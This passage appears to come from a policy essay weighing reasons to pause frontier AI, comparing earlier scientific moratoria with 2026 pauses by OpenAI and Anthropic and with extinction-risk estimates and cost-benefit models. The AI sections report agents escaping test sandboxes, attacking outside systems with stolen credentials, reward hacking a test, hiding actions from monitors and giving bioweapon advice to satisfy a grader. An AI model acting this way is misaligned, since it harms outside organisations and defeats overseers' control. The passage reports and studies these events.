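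In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Feng Zhang and colleagues responded in March 2019 with *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, in *Nature*; Berg was among the 18 signatories. They asked countries to pledge not to allow any clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, justified the decision openly and found broad agreement among its own people.

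No such treaty followed, but national laws have had much of the effect it would have had. Baylis and three colleagues surveyed them in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. The organisers of the third summit, in London in March 2023, still called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time". In May 2025, three organisations of cell and gene therapy specialists asked for a ten-year moratorium.

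A defender of the extinction-only view could reply that lack of public approval has never been the only reason to hold back heritable editing, since nobody has yet shown that it is safe. If someone did, governments might stop requiring consensus.

The cancellation of a balloon flight in Sweden is harder to explain away, because the flight itself posed almost no physical danger. It was part of SCoPEx, a Harvard project on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles high in the atmosphere. The researchers planned to test their equipment above Kiruna, in the far north, in June 2021, without releasing any particles. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups objected in a letter. They feared what the technology might do if anyone used it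 at scale, and complained that the planners had reached an agreement to fly without talking to the Saami, the Swedish government or the Swedish public.

On 31 March the project's own advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew. The flight never took place, and Harvard closed the project in 2024. Fear of the eventual technology contributed to the opposition, but the committee's stated reason was the lack of consultation. Stopping the flight meant giving up far less than stopping AI training would, so the case shows only that a lack of consent can be enough to stop something small.

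The most ambitious argument from legitimacy came a year later, in *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement* (2022). Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht, and colleagues asked governments to ban outdoor experiments and not to fund the technology's development, grant patents on it or deploy it. They mentioned poorly understood risks and the temptation to put off cutting emissions, but their central claim was that no existing institution could control the world's temperature fairly. They argued that the UN's environmental bodies are too weak and that five countries with vetoes dominate the Security Council. Their argument combines the legitimacy reason with the power reason, since a few strong states could decide the climate for everyone else.

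African environment ministers backed the idea of a non-use agreement in 2023, but governments have not adopted one. The proposal is therefore evidence that serious scholars think unfair governance can justify a halt, but not evidence that governments agree. It also sets no condition for lifting the halt, so it is closer to a ban than a pause.

### Mirror life

One recent call for a pause comes close to citing human extinction. In December 2024, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and nearly all life uses the same form of each. Researchers have imagined building a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise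 it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. Adamala and her colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. It left researchers free to make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. It estimated that the ability to build a whole mirror organism was at least ten years away, so stopping would disrupt little current work. The case supports the idea that an extreme and irreversible harm can justify an open-ended halt on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't show that lesser harms can't justify one.

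### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The companies that paused AI work in 2026 gave reasons more like Berg's than like Adamala's. OpenAI's pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face by agents taking a test called ExploitGym, in which models turn security flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the test gave the agents no direct access to the internet, so they had to find another way to reach it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved, which it had never meant to release.

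OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August 2026, describes what the company stopped. Immediately after the attack, it halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

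Its second reason was a new model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in its own safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

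OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. By then it had isolated its training systems more strictly and set up monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Fortune (2026) calls this an automatic pause, but OpenAI's August post leaves the pausing to its teams. The company also built a test with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after them in 56 per cent of trials when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but the company designed and ran the test itself, and its next pause came within the month.

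In September, OpenAI halted the training of its strongest models again, because a research model had exploited a faulty configuration and obtained some internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and tightened its network security.

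Outside reviewers were less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI for safety, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

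### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

In its first halt of 2026, before its publicised incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its models' reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month from April. Training could continue, but staff could not alter the tasks and rewards. The company explained the freeze in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August. It had been adding environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It had also accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which might teach them to hide what they are really doing. During the freeze, it flagged more than a tenth of the environments and reinstated them only after fixing them.

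On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. A contractor's test environment was open to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment failures: the models explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It stopped outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and shut down its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), a spokesperson said the company needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed computer systems in which it tests models. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting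 review.

Anthropic had taken a different public position two weeks before that post. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its own risk report.

Anthropic also ran an experiment relevant to whether such pauses reduce the danger, deliberately training a model on 80 environments that rewarded or allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's released models, behaved much better in simulations of the cyber incidents. If the result holds outside the company's simulations, stopping to repair flawed environments removes one cause of dangerous behaviour, but not all of them. In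 a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic, which was still delaying its next model in early December, gave a different kind of reason. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and had attributed it to the risk of theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the disclosure is some evidence that the delay is real.

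Anthropic came closest to giving extinction risk as a reason with a smaller measure announced the same day. It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) explains that the wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that researchers fear this process could escape human control and threaten human existence.

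| Case | What stopped | Main reason given | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Infection, drug resistance, cancer | About 7 months | Agreement on precautions at Asilomar |
| Cambridge, 1976 | Riskier recombinant DNA work in the city | Public safety; residents' consent | About 7 months | Residents' report and a city ordinance |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | New federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | Laboratory accidents | 3 years 2 months | A federal review procedure |
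| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Use in patients | Safety; lack of societal consensus | Continuing | – |
| SCoPEx, 2021 | One equipment flight | Lack of consultation; fear of the technology | Never resumed | Harvard closed the project |
| Solar geoengineering, 2022 | Nothing; governments have not adopted the proposal | No fair global governance | – | – |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Creation of mirror bacteria, if scientists and funders comply | Lethal infection across many species | Open-ended | – |
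| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to training environments | Cheating and flawed tasks | About a month | Repairs and new checks |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Hugging Face attack; cyber capability | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Security tests; higher-risk training environments | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks for most training | Real-time monitoring; stricter test rules |
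| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model's escape to the internet | 11 days | Attack tests and repairs |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | Security of weights; alignment | At least six weeks | Still running in early December |

Pauses prompted by a technical fault mostly ended when someone found a technical fix. Pauses that depended on public approval have tended to drag on, because nobody was responsible for finding out whether the public approved. Cambridge is the exception, since its council had appointed a board to answer that question.

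### How much the precedents prove

Most of the earlier pauses were small, so they are weak support for something as costly as a general halt to frontier AI. Berg's group deferred a few kinds of recombinant DNA experiment in a field with almost no commercial products; Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976. The gain-of-function pause affected a limited number of grants, and the Swedish decision stopped one balloon. A general halt to frontier AI would affect some of the world's most valuable companies. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to KTVU.

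The AI companies' pauses were also limited, though they did hinder the companies. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But both companies kept releasing products. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, while its next model was on hold, and that its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

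Many of the halts were also voluntary or nearly so. Berg could not force anyone to stop, and the US government in 2014 mainly withheld its own money. These cases are weak evidence against the extinction-only view if it covers only pauses imposed on others. The stronger counterexamples are the Cambridge moratorium, which a council requested from a university that wanted to proceed, and the national laws against heritable editing. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

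The stated reason for a pause may not be the real one, either. A company that wants to reassure investors might prefer to cite a faulty sandbox, which it can fix, rather than the risk of human extinction. Some of the staff who stopped OpenAI's training in July may have feared much worse than another break-in. But the break-ins had already happened, and they were enough to justify a short pause whatever else the staff feared.

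Wide acceptance does not make a reason good. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later decided that the alarm had been foolish, and many biologists came to think that they had exaggerated the hazards. Some virologists said the gain-of-function pause held up useful work on influenza. People also remember the moratoria that were adopted better than the many proposals that failed. A defender of the extinction-only view can therefore maintain that the Cambridge council and the legislators who banned heritable editing were wrong, but would then have to explain why Harvard should have been free to start its riskier experiments before the people living next to the laboratory had any say.

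## Whether extinction risk is enough

Extinction easily meets the standard for seriousness and irreversibility. It remains uncertain how likely AI is to cause it, how much a pause would lower that likelihood, and how much people would lose by waiting.

### Why AI might kill everyone

The usual argument for extinction risk has four steps. First, human intelligence is not an upper limit, so AI systems could come to plan, invent and persuade far better than people. Second, developers train these systems rather than writing out their goals, and can't reliably tell from a trained network what it will pursue, so a system may end up with goals they never intended. Third, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so such a system has a reason to gain power and avoid being switched off. Fourth, a far more capable system would probably win a contest with people.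 *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, quotes Hinton as saying it might do so with engineered viruses, with devastating cyberattacks or in "countless other ways".

Yudkowsky and Soares think the conclusion is nearly certain if developers build superintelligence with present methods. Amodei is more sceptical of the third step, which theorists call instrumental convergence. He has written that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often a tidy story about its behaviour turns out to be wrong. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies that Amodei should explain where the reasoning fails if his experience shows this. Amodei's point is a good reason to be less confident in the argument, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

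The July attack on Hugging Face supports part of the argument. SMARTmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, summarises the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how their test was scored so that they could cheat. So AI systems have already done serious harm that their developers did not want, in pursuit of a narrow goal. The attack doesn't show that the agents had any lasting ambition of their own.

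Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even a successful AI takeover might leave people alive. The probability of extinction must therefore be lower than the probability that people permanently lose control, though nobody knows by how much.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026, from answers it collected in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian site Portfolio, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 replies. One question asked for the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, in wording the Harvard survey borrowed. The median answer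 was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 researchers answered the same question in the 2023 round, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2. The median has since doubled, while the mean has barely moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, each of the three versions of the question already had a median of either 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers have become much more worried.

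The survey has other weaknesses. Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate all the incidents of 2026. The wording of a question can also change the answers by decades. Researchers expected an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098.

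The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives lower figures for a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, the figures rise to 5 and 10 per cent. A catastrophe could meet this definition without killing everyone, so the same experts must think extinction even less likely. But unlike the AI Impacts question, this one excludes a takeover that kills few people.

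Some people inside the companies give much higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews in which other company researchers gave estimates, but the interviewers found them through their own contacts and admit that they are not a representative group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty justified by the risk of extinction, quotes Amodei's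 estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%; mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%; mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 0.08% by 2030; 1% by 2050; 2% by 2100 |
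| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | The same | 1% by 2030; 5% by 2050; 10% by 2100 |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | About 50% |

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older poll, useful only as a record of past opinion, in which experts saw about a one in three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Those categories could cover far more than extinction.

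These numbers are judgements about something that has never happened. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. The evidence is good enough to rule out treating the risk as zero, but not to distinguish 2 per cent from 20 per cent. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of AI researchers in a recent survey nevertheless favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

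These estimates don't show how much a pause would reduce the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 3 per cent and thinks a year's work would remove most of it may have a strong reason to pause, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent and thinks it would still be 50 per cent after ten years has no reason to wait to reduce that risk.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed attempt to weigh the risk against the cost of delay. It takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

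His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, L1 the number they would have with it, and x the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching gives people an expected (1 − x) × L1 years. That is more than L0 whenever

x < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the age of the typical person. For L1 he supposes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07 per cent of healthy young adults in rich countries die each year, and at that constant rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that L1 was 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good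 as life is now, the limit would be 67 per cent.

The formula is correct, but it measures only average remaining years. Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die in a launch. The 97 per cent limit would then permit a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that. It is arguably worse than an equal risk that everyone dies, because only the survivors would benefit. But extinction is worse in another way, because it would leave nobody to have children or rebuild.

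Choosing between now and never also leaves out every pause, because a pause is meant to end.

### How long to wait

A second model lets the launch date vary. In it, people go on dying at a constant rate until the launch, while safety research steadily lowers the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and m1 the rate after a successful one, which is 1/1,400. Let r be the rate at which the risk falls. (If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105.) Expected remaining life is longest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

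(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

If the risk is already below that level, they should launch at once. The table gives some of the waiting times that Bostrom calculates.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
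| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10 per cent fall takes a risk of 20 per cent down to 18 per cent in the first year. Under the model, the best wait is longest, at many years, when safety improves at a moderate rate. When safety improves very slowly, another year of waiting barely reduces the risk and people keep dying, so it is better to launch even at a high risk. When safety improves very fast, waiting is worthwhile, but most of the danger is gone within months.

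At the AI Impacts median risk of 10 per cent, waiting is worthwhile under the formula only if safety work would cut the risk by at least a fifth each year. At 5 per cent, the yearly cut would have to be more than a third. These thresholds, which seem to weaken the case for most pauses, depend on an unrealistic death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. About 62 million people die each year, less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The higher rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over a lifetime when most come near the end, so the actual rate is the better guide for a delay of a year or two. With that rate and a 10 per cent risk, waiting is worthwhile if safety work cuts the risk by about 6 per cent a year. Bostrom's model therefore overstates the number of deaths during a short pause about threefold.

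Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the further off they are, usually lengthens the best delay. It shrinks the value of the centuries of life that superintelligence might add, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. Discounting can instead shorten the delay if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people would want that better life sooner.

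Bostrom also considers a pause that begins only when superintelligence is ready to launch. He expects researchers to learn fastest then, because they could study the system itself. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months and more and more slowly after that. The best pause then lasts about four months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 per cent. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the launch date should depend on the results rather than be fixed in advance, coming sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. He advises moving quickly towards superintelligence and then slowing down before using it.

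That advice assumes developers could contain a finished superintelligence while they studied it. In July, OpenAI could not contain much weaker agents. If a system might escape or deceive its testers, a pause would have to start earlier, while the testers were still more capable than the system.

Bostrom warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy". The analysis leaves out future generations and assumes people could simply choose the launch date, although a badly designed pause might shift the work to less careful developers or never end. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying for that reason.

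### Häggström's reply

Häggström calls the warning a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies readers will take from the paper. The criticism is partly fair, because many of the paper's most memorable sentences, including the comparison with surgery, appear without a reminder that they hold only on one ethical view. But philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully share, and someone who holds the person-affecting view needs to know what it implies.

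In his better objection, Häggström doubts that an average person offered a thousand-year life would accept a 95 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030, or 20 per cent, or even 1. Planners who overruled such people for their own good would be extremely paternalistic. He offers no survey to support this, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concedes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they had left. Even in the paper's version for people who are averse to risk, with safety improving by 10 per cent a year, the model's optimal launch date comes while the chance of killing everyone is still around one in five. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that expected years of life capture what matters to people about staying alive.

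Häggström also complains that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient can decide whether to have an operation and still want to know the odds. That is true, but nobody has asked the world's population whether it consents to superintelligence. This objection belongs under the legitimacy reason.

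### The deaths a pause might cause

Matthew Barnett set out a cruder calculation in the debate under his essay. Suppose AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve it. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, removing that one percentage point of risk would save an expected 82 million lives. Meanwhile about 68 million people would die each year from all causes. If AI would have saved every one of them, the pause would lose 680 million lives, or 8.3 per cent of humanity, which is about eight times as many as it saved. A two-year pause that halved the risk would also lose more lives than it saved, 136 million against 82 million.

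This result depends mostly on the assumption that AI would prevent every death. If AI would prevent only a tenth of them, the ten-year pause would lead to 68 million deaths and save 82 million lives, so it would pass. That pause breaks even if AI would prevent about 12 per cent of deaths. The two-year pause breaks even at 60 per cent, so it would pass even if AI would prevent half of all deaths.

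Slow clinical trials do not make the lower figures more realistic. If a cure would reach patients eight years after superintelligence arrives, a ten-year pause still delays it by ten years, and roughly as many people miss it as if the cure had been immediate. Fewer people would die because of the pause if superintelligence could only ever cure some of the causes of death, or if medicine would advance almost as fast without it. How fast medicine would advance depends partly on what is paused. If only the training of the largest general-purpose models stopped, hospitals and drug companies could still use existing models and specialised biological software. A halt to all AI research would lead to far more deaths.

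Counting years of life instead of deaths can also change the answer, because most of the people who die each year are old, while extinction would kill children too. Suppose AI would give each person it saved ten more years. The ten-year pause would then lose 6.8 billion years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, plus the ten that AI would have added, so removing one percentage point of risk would save about 4.1 billion years. The pause would still lose more than it saved, but by a much smaller margin than when counting deaths. It would save more than it lost if AI added fewer than about five and a half years per person. The more years AI would add, the weaker the case for a pause. If AI abolished ageing, a 90-year-old would lose as many years as a child, and the ratio of years lost to years saved would return to eight to one.

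The answer also depends on who is asked. Barnett cited figures that give a 25-year-old American man about a 4 per cent chance of dying before he is 45, so he can wait for safer AI in a way that someone of 85 can't. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. But many old people also care what happens to their grandchildren.

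### People who do not exist yet

The impersonal view reverses the result because it also counts the lives of possible future people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If civilisation could last a billion years, one per cent of its future would be ten million years. The ten-year pause that failed Barnett's test would then pass easily, because the people who died waiting would be very few compared with those who might live later.

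Even on the impersonal view, a pause should eventually end, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also end civilisation, and a safe superintelligence might help prevent them. Suppose those other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance each year of destroying humanity, superintelligence would remove them, and the risk from AI starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity is then most likely to survive if people wait about 22 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent. Under Bostrom's person-affecting model, with the same starting risk and rate of progress, it is best to launch at once. People who agree on the facts about AI could therefore differ by about two decades on how long to pause, depending on which of these views they hold.

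Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about which view most people hold. One argued that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and nuclear waste, and that nearly any politician would be horrified if humanity became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Another pointed to falling birth rates, and to a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad. Both may be right, since people may care somewhat about future generations and much more about their own families. If so, it could be reasonable for present people to give up some things for a pause, but not everything.

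Barnett's idea that AI systems might carry on civilisation, with lives worth as much as ours, also counts against using the impersonal view to argue for a pause. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the future empty, but a takeover by such systems would not, so the astronomical loss would not occur. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, and that a utilitarian who cares equally about all beings capable of welfare has no grounds for that preference. He compares AI systems replacing humans to each human generation replacing the last.

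The comparison is weak in one respect, because children learn much of what their parents value, and parents usually want their children to succeed them. Misaligned AI systems would succeed humanity after their makers had tried and failed to give them the right goals. The systems might also have no experiences at all, in which case a utilitarian would see no value in their civilisation, however long it lasted.

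Barnett replies that the uncertainty runs in both directions, since an AI civilisation could also turn out better than ours. His objection succeeds only if the better and worse possibilities balance. If an AI civilisation would on average be worth half as much as a human one, Bostrom's ten million years would shrink to five million, which is still enough to justify any pause anyone has proposed. If it would on average be worth as much or more, the case for a pause has to rest on the people who would die in the takeover, and by Barnett's arithmetic their deaths may not be enough to justify one. There is no good evidence about which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

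People can also simply want humanity to continue, as they want their language or town to survive. Democratic governments often act on such preferences, even though these aren't utilitarian reasons.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

A government does not have to settle these questions before it acts. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts benefits to present citizens, already supports spending far more than governments do on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They object to appeals to the distant future because, if a tiny gain in safety is worth almost any sacrifice, governments should impoverish their citizens to obtain it, and no democracy would agree to that.

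As a rough example, American agencies commonly value preventing one expected death at about $10 million. A 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance that all 340 million Americans die would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, worth $3.4 trillion at that rate. This estimate doesn't depend on placing any value on future generations or people in other countries.

Shulman and Thornley are writing about spending, but a pause could also cause deaths by delaying a cure. By the same method, each of those deaths must be counted as a $10 million loss, and a long pause could be unjustified for Barnett's reasons. Their argument is strongest for measures that cost money without causing deaths, such as safety research, protection against pandemics and secure data centres. It also supports short pauses, and pauses that exempt medical uses of AI. If one of these lowered the risk by even a tenth of a percentage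 point, a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars in company revenue would not be a good argument against it.

### How much risk justifies how long a pause

The table uses Barnett's figures to show how far a worldwide pause of each length would have to lower the probability of extinction to save as many present lives as would be lost because of the delay. The calculation excludes future people, so those who care about them can accept smaller reductions.

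| Length of pause | Reduction needed if AI would have prevented every death | Reduction needed if AI would have prevented a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.1 percentage points | 0.01 |
| One year | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Two years | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| Ten years | 8.3 | 0.83 |

A pause can't remove more risk than there is, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2 per cent and expects superintelligence to abolish death should reject a ten-year pause even if it would make AI perfectly safe. That person could accept a two-year pause only if it removed five-sixths of the risk. At the researchers' median estimate of 10 per cent, a two-year pause would need to remove about a sixth of the risk, which is plausible. At Irving's estimate of 50 per cent, it would need to remove only a thirtieth. For someone who expects more modest medical progress, even a 2 per cent risk would justify a two-year pause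 that removed a twelfth of it.

On any view, extinction risk justifies a pause only if the pause would lower that risk. If it would, then on the person-affecting view the risk is enough to justify a short pause at most published estimates. It is enough to justify a ten-year pause only if the risk is high and safety work is productive, or if AI would save far fewer lives than its supporters expect. On the impersonal view, it is enough to justify either pause at almost any estimate, unless AI successors would be as valuable as people or waiting would expose humanity to greater dangers.

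That condition is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed insecure test environments and faulty training tasks within a few weeks during their pauses in 2026, but that doesn't show that a few years would be enough to align a superintelligence. Bostrom adds that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a halt to training, so developers could advance faster than anyone could test the results once the halt ended. If only the careful developers stopped, the risk might rise.

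Governments could remove some of the danger without a pause by paying for more alignment research, requiring outside testing, and making companies secure their models against theft and escape. These measures would not be enough if capabilities grew faster than researchers learned to control them, as the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fear. The gap between capabilities and control would then justify a pause, and a government could try to measure that gap without first settling whether the chance of extinction is 2 per cent or 20.

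## Whether the lack of public authorisation is enough

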